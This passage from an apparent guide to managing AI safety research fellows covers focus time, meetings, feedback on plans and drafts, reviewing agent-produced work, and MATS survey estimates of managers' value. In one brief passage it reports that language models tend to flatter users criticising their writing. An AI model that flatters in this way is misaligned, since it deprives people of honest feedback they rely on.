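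The engineers considered 96% of these interactions helpful to someone but only 10% urgent, so most could have waited. Because 95% were spontaneous, an engineer who happened to get two quiet hours didn't know it until afterwards, and so hadn't begun anything that needed them. A manager therefore has to announce protected hours in advance, since people may still drop by when a calendar is empty.

Perlow and the engineers then tried setting aside quiet time, when people did not interrupt each other. After each phase, the group rated on a five-point scale how its productivity compared with before the trial.

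| Period | Rule | Share rating their productivity above average |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Quiet until noon, three days a week | 59% |
| Phase 2 | Interaction from 11 to 3 every day, quiet otherwise | 41% |
| Phase 3 | Same as phase 1 | 65% |
| A month later | Engineers continued on their own | 47% |

In a group of 17, these percentages correspond to 10, 7, 11 and 8 people. Perlow suggests that phase 3 did better than phase 1 because people had learned to plan ahead. The engineers' comments support that, but the ratings differ by only one person. The drop in phase 2 is a little more informative. Several engineers said there was almost too much quiet time for anyone to take it seriously, and that it split the day awkwardly.

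The printer launched on time, only the second product in the division's history to do so, and the division's vice president credited quiet time. But the study had no comparison team working without quiet time, and the ratings came from people who knew they were taking part in a study. Six months after the launch, little of the effect remained. When the next product fell behind, managers tried and failed to bring quiet time back. One engineer said they had no incentive to keep to it.

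Perlow attributes this to how the company rewarded people. Managers ranked engineers partly by their hours, and the comments on the top two mentioned 80 to 100 hours a week. When an experienced engineer said he was struggling to balance helping colleagues with his own work, the software manager told him to help on his own time. Quiet mornings did not change these practices, but managers did start checking on the engineers' progress less often, and Perlow still saw that difference two years after the launch.

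Research teams that share code and depend on each other's results are the closest match to this group. A fellow working alone has fewer colleagues with a reason to interrupt, and is more likely to suffer from messages or from having nobody to ask. But the phase 1 rule would be easy to try in either setting, since a researcher who gets stuck at 9 a.m. waits at most three hours for help and can still break the rule for something urgent. A research manager can also copy the change that lasted, without anyone's agreement, by no longer asking how things are going in the middle of the day.

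### Interrupted work can be faster

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports an experiment whose result seems to contradict all this. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager answering emails after a holiday. Everyone did three rounds of 12 emails, in varying order. One round had no interruptions. In the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes, with questions about human resources or unrelated ones, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party. Mark and colleagues subtracted the time spent on the interruptions.

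| Average | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to answer the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress, on a 20-point scale | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, on a 20-point scale | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort, on a 20-point scale | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

In an experiment by Mark and colleagues, people finished a set of emails about 10% faster when someone kept interrupting them. They made no more errors, though they wrote slightly less. The researchers think that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this adds to their stress. After only 20 minutes of interrupted work, participants reported more stress, frustration and effort. The experiment couldn't show whether they would get used to the interruptions or feel steadily worse.

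The speed result probably applies to very little of what researchers do. The participants had a fact sheet with the information they needed, and their errors were things like typos and misspelled names. A researcher can't rush noticing a flaw in an experiment, and may not find out for weeks that they missed it. But researchers also have routine work, such as expense claims and replies to organisers, and the experiment suggests that interruptions don't harm this work much. Ines could save it for the gaps between her meetings.

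Questions about the participants' own task were no less disruptive than questions about hot dogs. On this evidence, a manager who stops by to ask about a researcher's current experiment is interrupting them, though it may hardly feel that way to the manager.

Both studies predate coding agents. A researcher who supervises two agents has to check each one whenever it finishes a step or goes wrong, so some interruptions now come from the researcher's own tools, and quiet mornings won't prevent them.

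### Moving meetings and cancelling them

Graham held office hours so that he could advise startup founders and keep his maker's schedule. Several times a week he set aside time at the end of his working day, and a sign-up program placed the appointments next to each other. He admits that a meeting would still interrupt a founder whose day ended later, but the founder had chosen to book the slot.

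A research manager can protect researchers' focus time by holding one-on-ones at the end of their day. Twelve half-hour one-on-ones take six hours, which fit into the last 90 minutes of four days. The drawbacks are that the manager hears about most problems when other staff are about to go home, and that some researchers will be tired. Someone who concentrates best in the afternoon may prefer to meet first thing in the morning. Researchers should also be free to move their slot, for example to finish an analysis.

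The simplest way to find out which meetings to cancel is to ask researchers which ones help their work and which ones hurt it. Researchers may be too polite to answer honestly about meetings their manager runs, so an anonymous form could work better. Attendance at optional meetings is another clue.

Aether, a small independent research group, planned to hold weekly "pseudo-advising" meetings, in which members put research questions to each other and to visiting MATS fellows instead of to an adviser. According to *How we spent our first two weeks as an independent AI safety research group*, they cut these meetings back because they weren't reliably valuable. Sometimes members were held up by carrying out the work, and sometimes nobody in the room could answer the question. They kept a two-hour weekly reading group, which they found quite productive.

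LamaLab's *Meetings and Rituals* describes how this university research group, which does not specialise in AI safety, cancels all routine meetings for one week every quarter, including stand-ups and team check-ins. A permanent institute could copy this, but in a ten-week fellowship a manager would do better to cancel the group events and keep the one-on-ones.

Networking meetings can be worth attending even if they don't help the current work. A small gathering with the leaders of another organisation, for example, may lead to a job or a collaboration. This matters more for fellows than for permanent staff, because most fellows will soon need another position. In the MATS winter 2023-24 programme, the median fellow reported five more professional connections at the end than at the beginning. Of the fellows who did not name mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, half named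 the other fellows.

The exception only covers meetings where people get to talk. MATS fellows were dissatisfied with a lunch at FAR Labs, an AI safety office in Berkeley, because there were too many fellows for the number of people who worked there. An open-ended invitation to "grab coffee" is also hard to judge. Graham says such meetings barely disrupt a manager's schedule but take up half a maker's day. A manager who knows the field can tell a fellow which invitations are worth an afternoon, and suggest a call at 5:30 for the rest.

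### Written updates and outside requests

Updates take time to write, but colleagues can read them whenever they reach a natural break. Aether's members agreed to post daily goals and progress in their own channels, and to write something more detailed before the weekly check-in. To reduce friction, they chose versions of some other practices, such as tracking computing costs, that took no effort. They stuck to some of their plans and not others, and didn't think their workflow had had any significant bottlenecks.

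Updates that help only the person asking for them are good candidates to send in writing. On a Wednesday that Andy logged, a colleague visited for 40 minutes, explained the release plan, and then asked everyone for their status. Andy noted that the visit had some value for the colleague and virtually none for him.

Managers can also handle requests from outside the project, much as Holmes handled logistics for fellows at MATS. They can save less urgent ones, such as requests to complete surveys or chat with visitors, for the weekly one-on-one.

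Research managers also protect mentors' time by answering fellows' questions. When MATS surveyed its winter mentors, 95% said that time spent on an additional fellow would have been taken from their own projects. Research managers can protect that time only if they know the answers. One mentor complained that a research manager couldn't answer a fellow's questions about the extension application, so the mentor had to contact the people in charge of it.

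### Optional events

For the winter programme, MATS replaced its introductory course with seven weekly discussion groups on AI safety strategy. Fellows attended by default but could opt out. According to Rocket and colleagues, the median fellow went to four of the seven, while 51% said they would have preferred fewer and 5.7% many fewer. MATS planned to revise the readings and format, hold more of the sessions early in the programme, and make them opt-in, so that they wouldn't take up the time of fellows unlikely to benefit.

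MATS made strategy discussions opt-in just after changing one-on-ones from optional to compulsory. Both decisions make sense, because a fellow who skips a strategy discussion misses only that discussion, while one who skips one-on-ones may be stuck. The opt-in rule does have a drawback for shy fellows, because the discussion groups mixed people at random and so helped them meet. One fellow met more of the cohort that way, including people who rarely talked about anything except AI safety.

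Seminars at MATS were already optional, and it held fewer than in the previous programme, with 12 guest talks. Fellows who filled in the surveys rated the talks 6.8 out of 10 on average. About a third of the responses said the talk was better than expected, and 23% said it was worse. People will still sometimes choose a talk that wastes their time, and a manager who has seen the speaker before can help by saying who would benefit.

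### When managing takes up the time

A researcher in London described a technical manager who asks the team to write every morning with the outcomes they will achieve that day, and again in the evening. The team also has to prepare slides for weekly one-on-ones. The researchers are not pleased. The story is second-hand, and the manager may have had reasons for the rule, such as weeks without updates on a project.

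If each message takes ten minutes and the slides take an hour and a half, a researcher spends three hours and ten minutes a week on reports. That is about 8% of a 40-hour week, and not much less time than Ines's five meetings take. The reports may also distort the work. A researcher who must name something achievable by evening will tend to pick a small, safe task, and a day spent discovering that an idea doesn't work will look like a failure to deliver.

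Aether's members wrote nearly as often, since they also posted daily goals and progress. But they had chosen to do this, wrote for colleagues who did the same, and could drop whatever didn't help. A manager who asks for daily notes can keep most of these advantages by accepting two-line notes and never asking for slides.

There is a good case for daily contact in empirical work. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez, the mentor in the MATS research management pilot, argues that researchers in highly empirical fields need quick feedback to revise their ideas rapidly. A fellow who had worked with Perez for several months commented that his collaborators at MATS and another fellowship routinely booked too few meetings with Perez and underestimated the value of overcommunicating. A researcher left alone for a week can spend four uninterrupted days on an experiment that a mentor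 would have ruled out in five minutes.

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* also describes collaborators who propose better next steps than Perez would and need only a thumbs-up or minor comments each week. How often a researcher needs feedback therefore depends on how often their proposed next step turns out to be wrong. A manager could start a new fellow on daily notes and switch to weekly ones once the mentor has stopped changing the fellow's plans. Daily notes can resume when the fellow starts something unfamiliar.

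If the team wants to meet live every day, the time of the meeting matters more than its length. A 15-minute stand-up at 11 a.m. would break up all five of Ines's mornings and leave her with three unbroken half-days in her batched week. At 9 a.m., it would leave her three and three-quarter uninterrupted hours every morning.

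## Giving feedback on plans, experiments and drafts

Criticism is easier to act on the earlier a researcher hears it. Mara, the fictional fellow who trains probes, can rewrite a flawed plan in an afternoon. If nobody notices the flaw until she has a draft, she may have to repeat weeks of experiments or give up a claim. Drafts still tend to get the most comments because they contain so much text.

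### Is the question worth asking?

In the second week of her fellowship, Mara planned to train a probe on true and false statements about geography. She would take high accuracy as evidence that the language model keeps track of what is true. Developers might one day use such a probe to catch a model that is lying. Her research manager, Tom, could have commented on this plan in several ways:

| Tom's comment | What Mara would probably do |
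|---|---|
| "Could be stronger on generalisation." | Add a sentence about generalisation |
| "You only test the probe on geography." | Add more subjects at the end, if she has time |
| "A probe that had only learned which place names often appear together would score well too. How would you tell?" | Look for a test that separates the two explanations |
| "Try medical statements before you build anything else, and write down now what score would make you stop calling this a truth probe." | Run the test that week, knowing which result would change the plan |

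If Tom had made the most specific comment, Mara would have seen the 56% on medical statements in week 3 instead of week 5. He has never trained a probe, so he might not have thought of the place names. But he could have asked her for the most boring explanation of a high score, and she would probably have come up with something similar.

It also helps to ask who would act differently if the project succeeded. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, discussed this in a September 2025 interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He said that the people who decide whether to use a safety technique in a company's models want to know whether it solves a problem they care about, how much it harms performance, how much it costs to run and how hard it is to add. Academic papers often don't check how frequently a monitor goes off on harmless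 requests.

A manager can check this for Mara's plan with a calculator. Suppose one statement in 1,000 is a lie, and the probe classifies 91% of true statements and 91% of lies correctly. Out of 100,000 statements, it would catch 91 of the 100 lies and raise 8,991 false alarms, so 99% of its alarms would be false. The project could still be good science, but Mara should measure false alarms and be careful about promising a lie detector.

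For questions like this, Nanda advises outside researchers to talk to company safety teams during the project, and to contact junior members, who are more likely to have time. A research manager who knows someone suitable can set up the call in the first two weeks.

### How MATS graded research plans

In the winter 2023-24 programme, MATS required every fellow to submit a Research Plan halfway through the ten-week research phase. Fellows had to explain which AI risk motivated their work, give a theory of change for reducing it, and plan a project that would put the theory into practice. Ten former fellows graded the plans against a rubric, with these results:

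| Part of the plan | Points available | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | 15 |
| Theory of change | 40 | 32 |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | 32 |
| Whole plan | 100 | 76 |

Rocket and colleagues conclude that most fellows could formulate and present a research plan effectively. That may be right, but the rubric gave 60 of its 100 points to the reasons for the project, so a fellow with full marks for those and only 16 out of 40 for the planned work would still have scored 76. A manager reading a graded plan should therefore check the score for the planned work separately.

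MATS used the grades as feedback for fellows, as an internal measure of its success, and occasionally to help decide who entered the extension phase. These uses conflict a little, because fellows should point out the weakest part of a plan to get useful criticism, but wanting a good grade gives them a reason to hide it. Managers can reduce the problem by commenting on an ungraded version first. The research management team held a workshop and office hours on the assignment. One mentor said that the research manager knew better than the mentor what various reports should look like, so the mentor could concentrate on the content.

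The plan also gave fellows practice in applying for grants. MATS designed it around the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety research, and many fellows reused parts of their plans. Of the 42 who applied to the fund for the extension phase, 30 were funded. At the start of the programme, 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. Rocket and colleagues credit the redesigned plan and accompanying workshops, though ten weeks of research would probably have raised confidence too.

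Week 5, halfway through the programme, is late for a fellow to get the first serious criticism of their plan. If the question was badly chosen, they have five weeks left to answer a better one.

### Could the result change anyone's mind?

Encouragement without criticism can easily lead to the uninformative experiments that Holmes warns about in *About my Job*. Suppose Mara suggests an experiment, her manager Tom says it sounds great, and a week later she has a result. Both feel that the project is making progress, but neither has asked what she would have done if the result had been different. The next experiment builds on this one, and by week 6, admitting that the results don't bear on the question would mean discarding a month of work that Tom approved at every step.

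Some invented probabilities show why Mara was right to train a fresh probe on the medical data before trying a larger model. Suppose she thinks that bad labels and a failure to transfer between subjects are equally likely explanations for the 56%, and that only one of them is true:

| | Larger model | Fresh medical probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a low score if the labels are bad | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of a low score if the probe doesn't transfer | 80% | 10% |
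| Belief in bad labels after a low score | 54% | 90% |
| Belief in bad labels after a high score | 20% | 10% |
| Time needed | A week | One to four days |

Mara starts at 50%, so her belief in bad labels after a low score should be the chance of that score under bad labels divided by the sum of its chances under both explanations. For the larger model, this is 95 / (95 + 80), or 54%. She would have an 88% chance of spending a week to move only to 54%. The fresh probe would move her to either 90% or 10%.

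Few fellows will write out such a table, and they rarely need to, because a manager can ask what score they expect under each explanation. If the answers are nearly the same, the experiment can't distinguish between the explanations.

Ethan Perez, the mentor in the MATS research management pilot, gives similar advice about empirical work. He wants researchers to reduce their uncertainty as fast as they can, and a single message to a chatbot is often enough to find out whether an idea is promising. He thinks people who test ideas in the quickest way available can learn at least ten times as much in the same time as they would by launching a large training run. His example of a very good collaborator is someone who discusses a well-defined idea with him one day and reports the next day whether it worked.

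Perez gives new researchers more credit for carrying out ideas than for choosing them, since he usually sets the direction himself. Six months into research, he was still bad at some of the skills he lists, and he thinks most people could become good at them with 6 to 18 months of practice. So a manager shouldn't conclude from a slow first month that a fellow lacks talent. Perez wrote his advice for experiments on language models and excluded interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, which is Nanda and Mara's field.

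Nanda thinks much of the early work in interpretability shouldn't test a hypothesis. He divides a project into exploring, understanding and distilling. Exploring often takes more than half the time, and its purpose is to learn enough to ask the right question. Researchers who don't realise this feel they are failing because they have no hypothesis, or they settle on one too soon and get stuck. He suggests asking every day or two whether they have learned anything, and considering a different tool if they haven't. For example, a researcher at this stage usually learns more from reading a model's written reasoning than from measuring one accuracy figure.

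Managers can therefore ask "what would change your mind" too early. Insisting on an answer in week 1 may push a fellow into inventing a hypothesis. Once the fellow has a hypothesis and wants to spend a week on it, Holmes's warning applies in full. At that point, Nanda tells researchers to look for the one experiment that would really establish the claim, because they tend to run many experiments or very comprehensive ones instead.

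Outside criticism is most useful where researchers would otherwise wait a long time to find out whether they were right. According to Nanda, they learn within minutes or hours whether their code works, but may need days or weeks to learn whether they designed an experiment well, and months to learn whether the project was a good idea. A fellow on a ten-week programme may leave before learning whether the project was a good idea.

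### Does the draft claim too much?

Suppose Mara's fresh probe scores 88% on medical statements. The labels are probably fine, so the geography probe failed to transfer. In week 9 she sends Tom a draft whose abstract opens with the claim that language models have no general representation of truth.

Tom can check the abstract's claims without knowing much about probes by listing each one beside the result that supports it. Mara has tested one model on two subjects, and a different kind of probe might transfer between them. He writes, "Your results show that a probe trained on geography fails on medicine in this model. Which result supports 'no general representation'?" She can weaken the claim in five minutes, or ask her mentor whether there is time to test it.

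Nanda recommends putting a key limitation in the abstract, because many people read nothing else. He says experienced researchers, who often decide whom to hire, can usually recognise hype and think less of the people who produce it. Fellows may still worry that stating a limitation makes their work look weak, and he admits that a hyped paper can impress plenty of other people.

He also tells researchers to build a paper around the few ideas a reader will remember, instead of recounting everything they did. By the end of a project, researchers know it too well to tell what will confuse other people, so he advises them to show drafts to readers and fix whatever those readers don't understand. A research manager with no specialist knowledge is well suited to reading drafts, but Tom has heard about the probe every week since January and will fill in gaps without noticing, so another fellow's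 research manager would be a better test reader.

The order of comments matters too. If Tom corrects the grammar in a paragraph that Mara later deletes, he has wasted his time and distracted her from the claim. The abstract and main figure deserve attention first because more people will see them than the later sections. Presentations need the same checks, and they can also test an unfinished paper on many people. At the end of the winter programme, MATS asked the audience to grade fellows' ten-minute talks, with 50 points for what the fellow did, 30 for why and 20 for style. Each talk received 15 evaluations on average.

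Permanent teams can spread feedback from different readers over the year. In areas where experiments give little quick feedback, a sensible schedule is to talk to close colleagues every week, show work to researchers who know the general area every few months, and write for a wider audience about once a year. A wider audience needs a finished explanation, and writing one every week would leave little time for research.

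### When feedback makes people do worse

Holmes aims for "radical candor", a management term for challenging people directly while showing that you care about them, though challenging people doesn't come naturally to Holmes. Fellows face the same difficulty with each other. One fellow in the winter programme asked the MATS Community Manager whether to be more positive or more realistic when discussing other fellows' projects.

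Feedback can be frank without being useful. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from earlier research on how people perform after being told how well they did a task. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of people without it. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, and chance variation between samples couldn't explain this.

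In a later article, Kluger and DeNisi report that negative and positive feedback did not differ in their effects on average. A manager therefore can't avoid the harm by being nice. Their explanation concerns where feedback directs a person's attention. Feedback worked best when *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* found these conditions together:

- the person already knew the task;
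- the feedback helped them learn how to do it;
- it drew attention to the gap between their work and a goal, or to how fast they were improving;
- it did not draw attention to the person themselves.

If a manager says "You need to be more rigorous", a researcher thinks about what kind of researcher they are. "This table has no baseline, and last week's did" makes them think about the table and reminds them that they know how to fix it. On the theory that feedback works better when it directs attention to the work, praise like "you're brilliant" is also risky. So is a grade that counts towards a place in the extension phase, since a fellow who sees 61 out of 100 may think about their career before their theory of change.

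It is uncertain how well the finding applies to research managers. *REA Feedback Main Findings*, a summary by the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa), reports that the 1996 analysis drew on 131 controlled studies and that the effect of feedback depends heavily on circumstances. Research is also less familiar to a new fellow than most tasks are to the people who do them, and its goal is harder to define. The condition about familiar tasks suggests that new fellows may need to see a good research plan before they can use comments on their own plans.

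A manager should also limit feedback to the most important points, because people can only act on so much at once. If Tom leaves 40 comments on Mara's draft, she will probably start with the easy ones and may not get to the question about "no general representation" until the evening before the deadline. He could send that question alone and keep the rest for the next version. Timing also matters, because Mara can use serious criticism on Monday morning but is more likely to hear it as a judgement on her at 11 p.m. after a failed training run.

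### How much the manager needs to know

Holmes found that a manager could often help without a deep technical understanding of a fellow's work. In winter 2023-24, however, 40% of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS would hire three or four more research managers for summer 2024 and treat prior research experience as a key factor.

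The 40% is less damning than it sounds, because MATS had invited suggestions by asking which skills managers could develop, and all but one of the mentors who answered another question wanted to keep the same manager. About 15 mentors seem to have answered the survey's questions about research management, so 40% is probably about six people. At the start of 2025, MATS also hired Holmes, who had been a technical product manager in financial services for ten years.

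Part of the disagreement comes from using "technical" for two kinds of knowledge. Nanda mentors MATS fellows in pairs and meets each pair for 90 minutes a week. At the time of the interview he had about 16 fellows, which meant 12 hours of meetings a week. He often doesn't read their code, and hopes it isn't full of bugs. He offers prioritisation and "research taste", meaning good intuitions about high-level decisions, such as which direction to follow or which experiment would test an idea with little effort. Giving this advice takes him little time, and the fellows would need much longer to develop the same skills. He also tries to choose fellows who can already work fairly independently.

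Nanda's example supports Holmes on the details, since an adviser can be very useful without checking the code, but it also supports the mentors on experience, because he developed those intuitions by doing research. A manager without them can ask good questions but may not recognise a bad answer. Suppose Tom asks Mara whether her probe could be picking up something other than truth, and she says no, because she used equal numbers of true and false statements. Tom finds this reasonable, but an experienced researcher would see that the probe could still be using the place names to get the answer.

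Tom's best protection is to check confident answers on important points. He can write down Mara's answer and ask her to check it with her mentor, or show it to a colleague who has trained probes. This takes ten minutes, and several weeks of work depend on the answer. It won't help with questions he doesn't think to ask, so programmes have good reason to employ at least some managers with research experience and to assign those managers the fellows whose mentors are least available.

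Teams at AI companies usually have the opposite problem, because the lead is almost always a researcher. Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to do his own research, and took over the team when its lead stepped down a few months later, not knowing whether he would be good at it. He considers managing a very different skill from research, and says the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they are too busy or don't care about developing people. On his own team of about eight, he tries to give people some autonomy and room to grow, and points out that his life is easier if they are great researchers. This is a manager's account of his own team. He advises people to ask a supervisor's students or team members in private what they would change, so he would presumably want applicants to check his account too.

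### When agents produce more than people can read

Coding agents let researchers run more experiments and write more drafts, but people don't read any faster. The best evidence on the effects comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

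The firm reached the goal after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, that works out roughly like this:

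| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed, with a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The reviewers wrote more comments in total than before, but about nine times as many changes were merged without any person looking at them. AI review tools made up for some of the missing human review, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

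He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, although this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet. Unnoticed defects are a bigger worry in research, because a product fault may annoy customers within days, whereas a flawed experiment can produce a plausible number that nobody questions until someone tries to reproduce it. The study also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets, and the reviewers there were engineers, not research managers.

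Suppose a manager with six fellows spends 45 minutes reading a draft from each of them every two weeks, which takes two and a quarter hours a week. If agents triple the number of drafts, the reading will take six and three-quarter hours a week, more than the six hours that Holmes's figures allow for all follow-up work with six fellows. The manager will probably start skimming, much as the company's reviewers approved more changes without comment.

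Skimming has become riskier because good prose no longer indicates careful work. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers used to treat a clear, thorough paper as a sign of clear, thorough research, but that AI has made this sign unreliable. It proposes that peer reviewers mostly ignore the writing. A research manager can't do that, since a fellow's paper still has to persuade human readers, but should check the claims before judging the prose. Asking the fellow to explain the main result aloud, without the draft, is a quick way to find out how much of it they understand.

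AI systems can give some of the feedback. Nanda asks language models to criticise his writing. Because they tend to flatter, he pretends that a friend wrote the piece and wants brutal honesty. One model's critique of a blog post included a section headed "Slight Smugness". He also pastes one model's answer into another company's model and asks it to find flaws. The second model may find too many, but he prefers that to too few.

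Studies of peer review suggest treating AI comments as an extra opinion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. Tom therefore learns less from three favorable AI reviews of Mara's draft than he would from three favorable human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful and 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points a human would probably have caught.

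He et al. recommend planning review capacity as carefully as production, and deciding in advance which changes may go in without human approval. A research manager could agree on similar rules with each fellow. For example, an agent can check the references and formatting, and nobody needs to read the exploratory notes. But the fellow should be able to open the raw data and show a person where every number in the abstract came from. A fellow who can no longer do this should probably run fewer experiments at once, as Kane did.

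## How much research managers raise productivity

The most direct evidence on how much research managers raise productivity comes from surveys by MATS, in which fellows and mentors estimated how much less they would have done without a research manager. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI safety researchers who had a research manager and similar researchers who didn't.

### What MATS asked

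At the end of the winter 2023-24 programme, Rocket and colleagues asked fellows by what percentage research management had changed how much they accomplished, and how many productive hours they had gained over the ten weeks because of their research management meetings. Fellows who gained a steady number of hours each week multiplied it by ten, and those who got a single boost gave the hours gained from it. Mentors answered the same questions.

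| Estimated gain | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra accomplished, average | 14% | 12% |
| Extra accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours, average | 21 | 8.9 |
| Extra productive hours, median | 10 | 4 |
| Extra productive hours, all answers added up | 1,200 | 130 |

Of the 63 fellows, 56 filled in the final survey. Only about 15 mentors seem to have answered, judging by the total and average hours.

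The averages exceed the medians because a few people reported very large gains. In a comment on the MATS recruitment post, a fellow who had worked with Jeffrey Heninger said research management had improved productivity and later prospects by more than 100%. If one fellow in 20 reported a 100% gain and the other 19 reported 10%, the median would be 10% and the average 14.5%. The median is a better guide to what a fellow can expect. The average matters more for the programme's total output, but it can depend heavily on two or three people.

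Respondents also rated how likely they were to recommend the service. MATS turned the ratings into a net promoter score, the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below.

| | Average out of 10 | Net promoter score |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows, on MATS as a whole | 9.2 | +74 |
| Fellows, on research management | 7.9 | +23 |
| Mentors, on MATS as a whole | 8.2 | +37 |
| Mentors, on research management | 7.7 | +7 |

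The median MATS fellow called research management a small portion of the programme's value, while 38% of fellows considered mentorship the most valuable part. Mentors rated the time they spent with their research manager against what they would otherwise have done, and gave it an average of 7.3 on a scale where 5 meant about equally valuable and 10 meant at least ten times as valuable.

### Ten hours or ten per cent

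A fellow who works 40 hours a week for ten weeks works 400 hours. Ten extra hours is 2.5% of that, while accomplishing 10% more corresponds to 40 extra hours. The averages have a similar gap, since 21 hours is about 5% of 400 hours, while 14% is 56 hours. Rocket and colleagues describe the two questions as functionally similar, so the answers should have been much closer.

One likely reason is that a manager can improve a fellow's choices without the fellow working more hours. When Tom asked Mara, the invented fellow, what she would learn from repeating her experiment on a larger model, she dropped the plan and saved about a week, but she still worked the same hours. She could reasonably report no extra productive hours, or 40, depending on whether she thinks the week on the larger model would have been productive.

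Fellows may also have counted far fewer than 400 hours as productive to begin with. If a fellow does three hours of productive research a day, the programme contains 150 productive hours, and 21 more would be a 14% increase. The medians are harder to reconcile this way, because ten more hours would be a 10% increase only for a fellow with 100 productive hours, or two a day.

The wording probably affected the answers too. A fellow who vaguely feels the meetings gained them an hour a week will write 10, because the instructions are to multiply by ten. People may also choose 10% because it is the obvious round number for "some, but not a lot". The median mentor also answered 10%, despite reporting only four extra hours.

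For mentors, 10% may refer only to their mentoring. The median fellow communicated with their mentor for two hours a week. At that rate, a mentor with three fellows would spend about 60 hours on them over the programme. Four hours would be 7% of that, or 1% of 400 hours.

It's also unclear whether fellows subtracted the time they spent in the meetings. Ten half-hour meetings take five hours, so a fellow who reported gaining ten hours but forgot to subtract the meetings gained only five.

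### What the help was worth, and whether mentors could have given it

MATS asked fellows how large a grant they would have needed, in place of all their research management meetings, to be equally happy. Rocket and colleagues took the question from coach Lynette Bye's 2020 review of her own impact. Fellows' answers averaged $1,711, with a median of $1,000 and a total of $95,810. Mentors gave higher answers, with an average of $5,900 and a median of $3,000, and their total was $88,000. Rocket and colleagues suggest that mentors' answers were higher because they have better-paid jobs or value their own productivity more.

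The fellows' average valuation of $1,711 is surprisingly close to what their percentages imply. At the stipend of $30 an hour, 14% of 400 hours is worth $1,680, while the 21 hours would be worth only $630. The match could be a coincidence, since fellows were also putting a price on things like emotional support, and some who reported no extra hours still named a positive sum. But it makes it less likely that the hours figure alone captures what fellows thought they had gained.

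A research manager adds less if the mentor would otherwise have done the same work. MATS asked fellows how much of their research manager's value their mentor could have provided in the same amount of extra time, and whether the mentor would have agreed to spend that time. Only 7% thought their mentor probably or certainly would have given them better support than their research manager did.

Mentors were a little more optimistic about themselves, and all said they could have provided some of the research manager's value. Of the 14 or so who answered, 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time, 36% probably would have and 7% almost certainly would have. If the willing 43% could have replaced half of what the research manager did, the average gain of 14% would shrink to 11%, unless fellows had already allowed for this in their answers.

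The willing mentors would have had to spend their own time on it, though, and fellows would have had to ask for it. For 20% of mentors, taking on another fellow would have meant less time for their existing ones, so a programme that relies on mentors' goodwill may end up with fewer fellows.

### Other cohorts

In summer 2023, MATS coaching was still optional and the programme lasted eight weeks. MATS put the questions about hours and grants to fellows who had attended coaching at least once.

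| Fellows' answers | Summer 2023, optional coaching | Winter 2023-24, research management |
|---|---|---|
| Extra productive hours, average | 22 | 21 |
| Extra productive hours, median | 8 | 10 |
| Extra productive hours, total | 658 | 1,200 |
| Equivalent grant, average | $3,705 | $1,711 |
| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 |

The average grant was higher in summer in large part because one fellow answered $40,000 and, when MATS checked, confirmed it wasn't a typo. About 30 people seem to have answered the survey, and without that fellow the average would be roughly $2,500. The fellow cited help with choosing a project and navigating the field, career advice, and support during difficulties.

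The two average gains look the same, but the summer figure covers only people who chose to come and then answered the survey. If everyone else gained nothing, the summer programme produced 11 extra hours per fellow (1.4 per week) and the winter programme 19 (1.9 per week). Some of the summer fellows who didn't answer surely gained something, so the real difference is smaller, but it still fits the idea that compulsory check-ins help people who would never have booked a coach.

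Each hour of meetings may have achieved more in summer than in winter. According to MATS, the average summer fellow who used the coaching spent 3.4 hours in meetings, which works out to about six productive hours gained per hour of meeting. If winter fellows met for half an hour a week, they gained about four productive hours per hour of meeting. People who volunteer for help presumably have more to gain from it, and the ten fellows who used half of the coaching hours may have had the most to gain.

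MATS also published a retrospective on the four-month extension phase that began in April 2024. It covers 36 fellows and concludes that research management helped more in this phase than in the main programme. Mentors engaged less, fellows had to work more independently, and managers increasingly helped with conference submissions as fellows turned early results into papers. This account seems right, but it is based on 16 responses to a survey at the end of the phase, 18 follow-ups about five months later, and the impressions of MATS staff. MATS didn't publish percentages or hours for this phase.

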